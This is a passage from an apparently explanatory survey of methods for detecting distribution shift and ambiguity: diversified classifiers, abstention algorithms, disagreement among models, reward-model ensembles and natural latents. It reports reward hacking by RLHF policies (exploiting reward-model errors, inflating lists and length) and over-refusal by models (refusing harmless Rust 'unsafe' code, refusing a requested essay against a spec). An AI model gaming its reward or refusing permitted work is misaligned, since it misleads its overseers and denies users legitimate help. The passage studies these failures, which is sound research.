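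−ln [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the networks would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. If both give "cow" a probability of 90%, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it only 10%, the penalty falls to 0.20. Pagliardini and colleagues first tried to train both networks at once, but found this unstable.

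They also proved that the method works in a simple case where two cues, such as colour and shape, predict the label equally well in the training data and the first model uses only colour. A second model that minimises the D-BAT loss then uses only shape, if the unlabelled data contain new combinations of colour and shape.

In experiments, the unlabelled data did not have to match the test data exactly. The table gives the accuracy of the better of the two models:

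| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing next to a misleading digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Vehicles next to a misleading digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tissue scans from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

In the vehicle experiment, the other unlabelled images paired the digits with subjects such as frogs and cats, and most of the gain disappeared. On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in several visual styles, D-BAT hardly changed a single model's accuracy, even when the unlabelled data resembled the test data (51.1% with D-BAT, 50.4% without).

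Because D-BAT rewards the second network simply for disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data, the second network can take the shortcut that DivDis avoids. It can learn to tell the unlabelled data from the training data, then give the correct answers on the training data and reverse the first network's answers on the unlabelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature.

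### The mix of unlabelled data

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the performance of DivDis and D-BAT depends on the spurious ratio, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the misleading rule gives the right answer. DivDis works best at a ratio of 0.5 and D-BAT at 0. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these values.

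The cow and camel example shows why. At a ratio of 0, the unlabelled pictures show only cows on sand and camels on grass. The animal rule disagrees with the background rule on all of them, which D-BAT rewards. But DivDis penalises total disagreement, so it pushes its second head away from the animal rule. In a simple two-dimensional version of the problem, DivDis's second head learned a boundary halfway between the two rules. At a ratio of 0.5, all four combinations of animal and background are equally common. The animal rule is then independent of the background rule, as DivDis requires, but D-BAT penalises it for agreeing with the background rule on cows on grass and camels on sand. At a ratio of 1, the two rules never conflict on the unlabelled pictures, so neither method can separate them.

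Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this dependence in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Their method, ACE, requires the developer to specify only a minimum share of unlabelled inputs on which the rules conflict. If there are 1,000 unlabelled pictures and the minimum is 10%, ACE finds the 50 pictures most likely to be labelled "cow" by the first head and "camel" by the second, and the 50 most likely to be labelled the other way round. It trains the heads to give those answers more confidently and leaves the other 900 alone. This can turn small initial differences between the heads into two distinct rules.

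Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets in which the misleading cue was perfect, varying the true share of conflicts from 10% to 100%. With its minimum set at 50%, ACE beat DivDis and D-BAT when the true share was at least 50%, but it did poorly below that because it forced disagreement on pictures where both rules agree. With the minimum set at 10%, ACE was the best method at a true share of 10%, but its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common. The developer still has to know something about the novel data, though less than before.

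ACE also assumes that human concepts have their boundaries in regions where the network represents few pictures. Its training pushes the boundary between "cow" and "camel" into such regions. Daniels and colleagues cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in support of this assumption. Because ACE relies on it, ACE cannot independently test whether models and people share concepts.

Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on language models, which had to detect whether an event happened or whether someone altered the measurements to make it look that way. On untampered examples, "the event happened" and "the measurements show that it happened" are either both true or both false, so a model could learn to predict either one. Without using the untrusted measurements, ACE performed about as well as existing methods. The researchers describe this as an early application and think the approach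 may also help with goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

### Architecture and the number of models

Even a suitable mix of unlabelled data does not guarantee a useful alternative classifier. Benoit and colleagues tested both methods with different architectures and kinds of pretraining, assuming that the better of the two resulting classifiers could always be identified. Replacing the best network with the second best reduced accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of which would work.

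The best architecture also depends on the unlabelled data. In an experiment with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues kept the training images fixed and used two sets of unlabelled images. With one set, a plain feedforward network scored 89.2% and a ResNet18 scored 56.7%. With the other, the feedforward network scored 55.4% and the ResNet18 scored 77.0%. The researchers constructed the two sets to produce this reversal, so the experiment doesn't show how common such reversals are.

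On the version of Waterbirds with a perfect misleading cue, training five models instead of two did not improve D-BAT's worst-group accuracy, which stayed at 57.1% with the second-best network. Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone does not guarantee an accurate model. Suppose the novel inputs are two pictures, a cow and a camel. The three wrong ways to label the pair are cow–cow, camel–camel and camel–cow. Any two of these differ on at least one picture, so they are diverse, but none gets more than one right. In general, for n novel inputs there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that differ from each other on at least half of the inputs while none does better than guessing. DivDis and D-BAT succeed with only two models because the network's inductive bias already favours a few sensible rules.

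A search may also miss an alternative classifier because of its loss function. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) found that losses researchers use to maximise disagreement between models are inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data, the model with the lowest loss need not be the one that disagrees most. The paper proposes a replacement loss. Until a search is known to be reliable, its failure to find an alternative is weak evidence that none exists.

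The need for unlabelled data is a more basic difficulty, since nobody can collect samples of a situation no one has foreseen. *Predicting is not Understanding* reduces this need by training models to respond to different changes in the same training image. It calculates how strongly each model's output would react to a small change in each pixel, and penalises pairs of models whose patterns of reaction overlap. Two models could satisfy this by reacting to meaningless patterns of isolated pixels, so a second penalty restricts them to the kinds of variation found in natural images. On questions about photographs, the method produced three models that gave the same answers to most familiar questions but relied on different parts of the picture.

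*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts D-BAT to work without a separate collection of novel inputs. *DIVERSE* adds small adjustable layers to a trained network and searches their settings for versions of the network that are equally accurate but predict differently. It found such versions for handwritten digits, chest X-rays and CIFAR-10 without retraining. These methods can show that a task is ambiguous, but without a sample of the novel inputs they cannot show whether the ambiguity affects the cases the model will be used on.

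### Refusing to answer where a rival classifier disagrees

A developer who cannot tell which of two classifiers is right can have the system abstain where they differ. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this idea into an algorithm, Rejectron, with a guarantee that holds for any change in the inputs. It makes four assumptions:

- There are two labels, and the correct rule belongs to a known class C of classifiers.
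- The correct rule stays the same when the inputs change.
- C has a finite VC dimension d, the largest number of points that classifiers in C can label in every possible way.
- The developer has n labelled familiar inputs and n unlabelled novel ones, which an adversary may have chosen.

The algorithm first trains a classifier h that fits the labelled data. It then looks for another classifier in C that agrees with h on every labelled input but differs from it on as many unlabelled inputs as possible. If the two differ on more than a chosen share ε of the unlabelled inputs, the algorithm rejects every input on which they differ and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no such classifier differs from h on more than ε. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the unlabelled inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

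Ordinary training can find the rival. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, the developer builds a dataset with 1,001 copies of each labelled input, given its correct label, and one copy of each remaining unlabelled input, given the opposite of h's label. A classifier that contradicts h on one labelled input makes 1,001 errors on its copies, more than it could avoid by contradicting h on every unlabelled input. The classifier in C with the fewest errors on this dataset is therefore the rival the algorithm needs.

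Suppose that a vaccine works only if it was stored within some temperature range, and that C contains every possible range. Doses stored at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 degrees worked, and doses stored at 0 and 12 degrees did not. The classifier h predicts that doses stored between 3 and 7 degrees work. The unlabelled doses were stored at 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 15 degrees, and ε is 20%.

A range from 0.5 to 11.5 degrees also fits the labelled data, and it differs from h on the doses at 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 and 11 degrees. That is 60% of the doses, so the algorithm rejects those six. The remaining doses are at 4, 5, 6 and 15 degrees. Any range that fits the labelled data includes the first three, and none can reach 15 without also including 12. No rival can differ from h on these four doses, so the algorithm stops. It predicts that the first three work and that the last does not, and all four predictions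 must be right.

The correct rule is in C and fits the labelled data, so it is one of the possible rivals. If h were wrong on unrejected inputs that made up more than a share ε of the unlabelled data, the correct rule would differ from h on those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped. This proves that errors are rare, even if the developer does not know which rival is the correct rule.

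Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to future inputs from the same two distributions. Let

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm rejects at most a share ε* of familiar inputs and makes errors on at most 2ε* of novel ones. The VC dimension of temperature ranges is 2, because no range can include two temperatures and exclude one between them. With n = 100,000 and 95% confidence, the limits are about 4.5% for rejections and 9% for errors.

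This guarantee doesn't limit how many novel inputs the algorithm rejects, which could be all of them. For inputs that are at most w times as likely under the novel distribution as under the familiar one, the share rejected is at most w times the share of familiar inputs rejected. Beyond that, no useful limit exists. The error rate also counts all novel inputs, including rejected ones. If the algorithm rejects 90% of novel inputs and makes errors on 5% of them, half of its answers are wrong.

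The algorithm can also fail to flag novel cases when they are rare. If nine of the ten vaccine doses had been at familiar temperatures and only one at 9 degrees, the best rival would have differed from h on 10% of them. That is below the 20% tolerance, so the algorithm would have labelled the unusual dose without warning. A low average error rate doesn't rule out an error on the unusual case, which may be the one that matters most.

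The guarantee is also weak for large networks. If d were one million, reaching an ε* of 10% would take about 20 billion labelled inputs and as many unlabelled ones. If C contained every possible rule, then for every input outside the training data, some rule would fit the training data but give a different label, and the algorithm would have to reject nearly everything new. The no-free-lunch theorem applies here too, since the algorithm needs the inductive bias that comes from restricting C to label new inputs. If C contains only classifier B and other rules about the background, a cow in the desert may produce no disagreement, and the system will label it a camel instead of rejecting it.

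The possible guarantees are weaker when even the best rule in C is sometimes wrong. If that rule has a 2% error rate on both familiar and novel inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that both its error rate on novel inputs and its rejection rate on familiar ones stay below 5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on lower-case letters, then added either capitals or thousands of near-copies of misread letters to the test set. For suitable thresholds, their method made few errors on the new inputs and rejected few familiar ones. An earlier method, which decides what to reject without seeing the test inputs, had an error rate of 0.81% on the capitals but 76.78% on the near-copies. Unlabelled test inputs help with the near-copies because they stand out as a group even when each letter looks normal. However, the simplified version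 only trained a model to distinguish new inputs from familiar ones, so the experiment did not test the search for rival models.

Finding the best rival can take impractically long, because for many classes nobody knows a fast way to find the classifier with the fewest errors. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first complete algorithms that remain efficient as the number of input features grows, for simple classes such as halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary. For the same problem, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) adds an algorithm that fits a polynomial to the labelled data and then learns which inputs to reject.

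### Agents that stop at the first disagreement

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to agents that take a series of actions. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by imitating an expert. The developer has recordings of the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took in a familiar environment, but only recordings of situations from the new environment. For example, a company might have full data from its own cars but only dashcam videos from another city, which show the road but not the steering.

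The algorithm picks one policy that fits the demonstrations and a small group of others that also fit, called validators. The agent follows the chosen policy until any validator would act differently, then stops. For example, a car that had learned only on dry roads could pull over in a blizzard, where policies that were identical on dry roads diverge.

With a small group of validators, the agent will usually stop before it does something the expert would not have done. Suppose someone draws nine validators and a tenth policy at random from the same pool. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the first to depart from the chosen policy, so the tenth departs before all nine validators at most one time in ten. Goel, Pei and Wang use a result from game theory to extend this to any fixed policy in the pool, including the expert's. The number of validators needed depends on how often the developer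 will tolerate a late stop, not on how long the task lasts or how many policies are in the pool.

For policies without randomness, the guarantee limits both how often the agent stops in the familiar environment and how much worse than the expert it performs in the new one before stopping. Both limits roughly halve with four times as many demonstrations. If policies choose actions at random, a single difference in their actions means little, so the algorithm adds up the differences between their action probabilities and stops when the total passes a threshold. Halving the limits then requires at least eight times as many demonstrations in the worst case.

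Stopping is not always safe, because a car that matches the expert's driving until it stops might still stop somewhere dangerous. Goel, Pei and Wang therefore also analyse a version in which the expert takes over and losses count until the end of the journey. They prove a limit for this version too, but it assumes that an expert is available and knows what to do.

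## Disagreement between models as a warning sign

A developer can also compare models that weren't trained to disagree, such as copies trained with different seeds or models from different companies. When these models disagree about a case, it is probably unclear or unfamiliar, but they may still be wrong when they agree.

A second model is most useful when the first is confidently wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) notes that a model's own probabilities show how confident it is, but not whether it is right to be. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example from translating software. Developers tried a second model because of cost, and on one unit of code its output behaved differently from the first model's. That was how they first discovered that an accepted translation was wrong. The paper calls the signal asymmetric because agreement is weak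 evidence of correctness, but disagreement is strong evidence that a case deserves a look.

Disagreement may show only that a case is hard. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) studied a panel of AI models that forecast price changes. The average error was 10.3 percentage points where the forecasts were closest together and 21.1 where they were furthest apart. Always predicting no change would have given errors of 9.9 and 21.2 points, so the models' agreement was not a sign of skill. Their disagreement was still a useful warning, because they disagreed most about prices that later moved a lot.

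### How optimisation creates novel inputs

Reward models are an especially important case because they stand in for human values. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. If two responses to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person would choose the first is

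1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of one point therefore means a probability of about 73%. Developers use these scores to steer another language model, called the policy, towards better responses.

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead changes the policy's weights to raise its average score. It usually includes a penalty, scaled by λ, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original one.

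Both methods change which responses the reward model has to score. Best-of-64 sampling can make a response at most 64 times as likely as before, since the response has to be among the 64 samples. RLHF can increase the likelihood much more, so responses that the original policy almost never produced can become typical. In the ideal solution, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds against another by e^(1/λ), which is about 22,000 for λ = 0.1.

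Optimisation also favours responses that the reward model overrates. A score is the response's true quality plus an error, and a high score can come from either. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of the top response's lead in score over a typical response is error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the top score among K candidates overstates that response's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, if the errors have variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. This limit doubles when K rises from 4 to 256, so searching more candidates can exploit more error.

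Reward hacking occurs when a policy gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a reward model therefore has to be reliable on the outputs the policy produces during optimisation, as well as on those already labelled.

### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward models still agree on such outputs in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. They used three model sizes and three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries faithful to a news article.

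The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data. For the largest size, with three billion weights, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the researchers used best-of-n sampling, the models often chose different summaries:

| Candidate summaries | Same choice, same pretraining seed | Same choice, different pretraining seeds | Expected by chance |
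|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Agreement decreases down each column partly because larger sets of candidates contain more near-ties. This does not explain the gap between the columns, which shows that reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed less often than those that differed only in fine-tuning.

The scores show the same pattern. When a reward model chose among 64 candidate summaries, it scored its choice 2.2 points above an average summary. Other reward models from the same pretraining run scored that choice 2.0 points above average, and those from different runs scored it 1.7 points above. Reward models from the same pretraining run therefore share some overestimates.

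RLHF gives clearer evidence of a shift, because Eisenstein and colleagues compared how reward models ranked five responses per prompt throughout training. The rankings became less similar as the policy changed, especially when λ was small. They again differed more between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model and tested whether their disagreement predicted their errors. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Choosing the pairs on which the models disagreed most for people to label was no better than choosing pairs at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too alike because they shared their pretraining.

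### What reward-model ensembles catch

An ensemble of reward models can turn disagreement into a lower score. The simplest rule averages the members' scores, and more cautious rules take the lowest score or subtract a penalty for variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. For a set of possible rewards r, the cautious score is

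−β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

where a smaller β means more caution. As β grows, the result approaches the mean, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. If the possible rewards are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

An invented example with five reward models and β = 1 shows what these rules can and cannot do:

| Response | The five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
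|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploits one model's error | 1, 1, 1, 1, 11 | 3 | 1 | −7 |
| Exploits an error all five share | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both cautious rules rank the second response below the good answer, but every rule ranks the third response highest. Hahami and colleagues note that a variance penalty helps only if the variance tracks the true uncertainty. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five models and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimate is about 71% of the true variance.

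Ensembles do help in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to compare best-of-64 summaries with ordinary ones from the same policy. Summaries chosen by one of the largest reward models won 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% when they had different fine-tuning seeds and to 90.0% when they had different pretraining seeds. The cautious rules performed about as well as the mean.

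Pretraining diversity also reduced reward hacking in RLHF. With the smallest reward models, lowering λ from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the average score that the larger reward model gave the summaries. The score fell by 1.33 points when a single small model guided the policy, by 0.85 when the policy followed the average of models with different fine-tuning seeds, and by 0.47 when it followed the average of models with different pretraining seeds. The larger model had learned from the same preference data as the small ones, so it may share some of their errors. A separate language model that had not seen those data detected more reward hacking.

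### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent. Only about 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data were lists, but after RLHF about half of the policy's responses were, even when the full ensemble supplied the reward. On the news task, which rewarded avoiding false statements, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the originals. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, and the reward models all extended this preference far beyond the lengths in their training data.

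The researchers suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where every reward model extrapolates wrongly in the same way.

Different base models are another source of diversity, and they can differ in their values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Two from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across all ten, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based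 models did, and words about relationships lower.

When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, the difference between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma mostly disappeared after about 100,000 preference pairs, but both still differed from models built on Alibaba's Qwen. This disagreement shows that the preference data had not settled what the models would favour. Someone who built ten reward models on Llama might see them all favour freedom and wrongly conclude that the human labellers did too.

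*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) found that ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave quite different scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. Some of this spread may be harmless. Preference pairs determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change a model's predictions. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective to remove this arbitrary constant before they combined scores.

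Banerjee and colleagues propose letting the policy change less where the reward estimates vary more. In a simulation with three possible responses, this reduced the risk of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. But the simulation assumes that the errors in the reward estimates average out to zero. If every reward model shared a preference for lists, this assumption would be false, and the shared preference would produce no extra variance.

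### Conflicts between values

Some cases are unclear because two legitimate values conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to look for such cases. They wanted to test model specifications, the documents companies write to describe how their models should behave.

The researchers began with 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that set the two values against each other, along with two variants in which the user clearly favoured one side. One request was for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000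 scenarios, from which they selected 300,000 that were sufficiently different from one another.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each scenario. For each scenario's two values, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then scored the actual responses on that scale. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger one as their measure of disagreement. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 of the scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000. These rates do not apply to everyday requests, because the scenarios were designed to be difficult.

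The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's specification. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each response complied. All five responses failed or were ambiguous in 9.7% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Because a more varied set of responses should be more likely to include an acceptable one, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the specification itself was often at fault.

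Reading individual scenarios revealed several kinds of fault:

- **Contradiction.** The specification told models to assume good intentions but also to avoid enabling harm. For some requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses, helping broke one rule and refusing broke the other.
- **Ambiguity.** It asked for an objective point of view, but did not settle what that meant for a question such as whether to charge different prices in richer and poorer regions.
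- **Missing detail.** When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways to stay safe and others offered nothing, but the judges rated all the responses as equally compliant.

The judges also disagreed with each other. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of responses. They disagreed, for example, about a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. OpenAI's o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that the omissions made it inaccurate. The compliance figures are therefore uncertain, especially because o3 was both a judge and one of the models under test. But the judges' disagreements helped locate unclear wording.

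### The four possible outcomes

When a developer uses disagreement as an alarm, each case has one of four outcomes. Kohli's panel of nine language models, which judged pairs of sentences, shows how common each can be. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 290 of those, and the majority was right on 720 items in all. The other figures in the table follow from these by subtraction, if the alarm goes off unless all nine agree and the majority decides the answer:

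| Outcome | Items out of 1,000 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree, answer right | 290 | The developer can safely use the answer, but cannot tell this case from a shared error by looking at the answers |
| Models agree, answer wrong | 29 | The error goes unnoticed until someone checks it against outside evidence |
| Models disagree, answer right | 430 | Someone spends time checking a correct answer, but may find an unclear question or rule |
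| Models disagree, answer wrong | 251 | Someone has a chance to correct the error |

The alarm would catch 251 of the 280 errors, or 90%, but a person would have to check 681 items. It can work even when every model is wrong. Kohli found 51 items that all nine models got wrong, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The models all chose the same wrong label on 29 of these. On the other 22 they must have split between the two wrong labels, so the alarm would still have gone off.

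The number of errors that disagreement fails to reveal depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury*, all the models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of competition mathematics problems, 3.0% of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Some of the MMLU-Pro cases may be mistakes in the answer key.

Disagreement between models does not show which model is right. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for code that used Rust's "unsafe" feature, a normal part of the language. Larger models refused, apparently because of the word "unsafe", while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless, so always following the most capable model would have given the wrong result.

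People may also disagree about the right answer to questions about values. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the refusals broke the specification's rule about presenting any point of view on request, though the models appeared to be following its rule about accuracy. Whichever rule should have taken priority, the models' agreement hid the conflict between the two rules.

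### How shared error silences the alarm

The alarm becomes less useful as models share more of their errors. Suppose two models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on 100. The developer uses the first model's answers and checks a case whenever the second model disagrees. These invented figures show what happens as the correlation between their errors grows:

| Error correlation | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Accuracy when the models agree |
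|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 72 | 28 | 72 | 96.7% |
| 0.4 | 54 | 46 | 54 | 94.8% |
| 0.6 | 36 | 64 | 36 | 93.1% |
| 0.8 | 18 | 82 | 18 | 91.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |

As two models' errors become more correlated, the models disagree less often and their disagreement reveals fewer errors, even if neither model becomes less accurate. A developer could mistake the drop in disagreement for progress. With a correlation of 0.6, the models disagree on 72 cases, the same number as two models with independent errors that are each wrong on only about 37 cases.

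Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this for reward models and other systems that give numerical scores. If every model overrates a response by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the response were that much better. Disagreement measures only the errors that differ between models, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or a further assumption.

Real models' errors can be correlated enough to weaken disagreement as a warning sign. On 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 71% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.60. By the same calculation as in the table, a second model of this kind would also be wrong on about 72% of the pairs the first got wrong, so disagreement would not flag those errors.

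A weaker model with more independent errors does not necessarily give better warnings. On Hossain and colleagues' general preference data, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones. Given the groups' average accuracies, checking for disagreement with a second leading model would miss about 48% of a leading model's errors and raise false alarms on 6% of items. Using a smaller model instead would miss about 43% of the errors but raise false alarms on 29% of items, because the smaller model is so often wrong itself.

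The amount of disagreement on novel inputs also depends on how the models were trained. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) analyses models that fit a fixed dataset exactly. Outside the data, the disagreement between these models reflects their random starting weights. Doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance between the models, although the data are no more ambiguous.

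Training can also remove disagreement without removing the uncertainty. In Young's example, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, every label equals the same hidden bit, 0 or 1, which has no effect on labels in the first. A single label from the second region would reveal the bit, but no amount of data from the first can. The best prediction for the second region is therefore 50%. Models that all learn this prediction agree perfectly, even though none of them has any information about the answer.

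## When equal predictions guarantee translatable concepts

Two agents can make the same predictions using quite different hidden concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which one agent can still be sure that its concept is recoverable from the other's. Their theorem is part of work on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of mind would settle on the same concepts.

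### Two agents and two conditions

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a latent, a hidden variable that explains how the observations are related. Alice's is Λ_A and Bob's is Λ_B, and they may have nothing obvious in common. The theorem assumes that both models give the same probability to every possible pair of observations:

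P_A(X₁, X₂) = P_B(X₁, X₂)

Alice wants to know whether her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. She wants this guarantee without inspecting Bob's model, so it has to hold for every latent he might use. The answer depends on two conditions:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, or P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, seeing X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂.
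- **Redundancy.** Each observation alone determines the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions. Either portion reveals the temperature almost exactly, and given the temperature, the molecules in one portion provide no further information about those in the other.

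### Why the theorem holds in both directions

If both agents' latents mediate, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is also redundant.

To see why redundancy is enough, suppose that some value b of Bob's latent were compatible with Alice's being either "hot" or "cold". Given b, X₁ would sometimes indicate "hot" and X₂ would sometimes indicate "cold". Because Bob's latent mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given b, so X₁ would sometimes indicate "hot" while X₂ indicated "cold". This can't happen, because both observations always reveal the same value of Alice's latent. Every value of Bob's latent must therefore determine the value of Alice's.

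For the other direction, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. This is odd but legitimate, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing about X₂ by seeing X₁ again. The guarantee must hold for any latent Bob could use, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well, and these two requirements together are redundancy.

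Alice's latent has to mediate because otherwise the guarantee could hold trivially. For example, a latent that always equals zero is a function of anything Bob might use, but it explains nothing. If both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in how they label the same information.

### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose someone flips a coin 2,000 times. X₁ is the first 1,000 flips and X₂ is the rest. The coin's bias is its probability of landing heads, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The bias mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂, because the flips are independent given the bias. It is also roughly redundant, because either batch alone is enough to estimate it to within about 0.03.

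Now suppose that Alice's latent includes both the bias and its cause, which is either a bend in the coin or an off-centre weight. She considers the two causes equally likely whatever the bias is. Her latent still mediates, but it is not redundant, because she cannot learn the cause from any number of flips. If Bob's latent is the bias alone, he and Alice make identical predictions about both batches, but she cannot tell from his latent which cause he would name. The difference could matter if someone hammered the coin flat, which would correct a bend but not a misplaced weight.

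Many human concerns may resemble the cause more than the bias. A reader commenting on the online version of *Natural Latents* points out that people often care about things that typical sensor readings do not come close to determining.

### How approximate the conditions can be

Real observations rarely meet both conditions exactly. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) gives the example of two observers who each see the same random bit, which is an exact natural latent. If there is a 1% chance that a fresh random bit replaces the second observer's copy, the observers still share 0.955 bits of information, but the only variables that both can compute with certainty are constants.

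Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow for errors, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about a latent that remains, on average, after seeing one observation. The mediation error ε_med is the information that the observations still share when the latent is known. The uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's is then at most

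ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med is the error of Bob's latent and ε_red the error of Alice's.

The variable in their worked example is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch, which is coarser than the bias. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. If Bob's latent is the bias, which mediates exactly, it determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

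The majority is a poor mediator, however. If the first batch was 90% heads, the second probably was too, and "mostly heads" doesn't convey that. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, of which the majority can account for at most one. Alice could do better by dividing the range of possible biases into equal intervals and recording which one contains the coin's bias. The approximate errors are:

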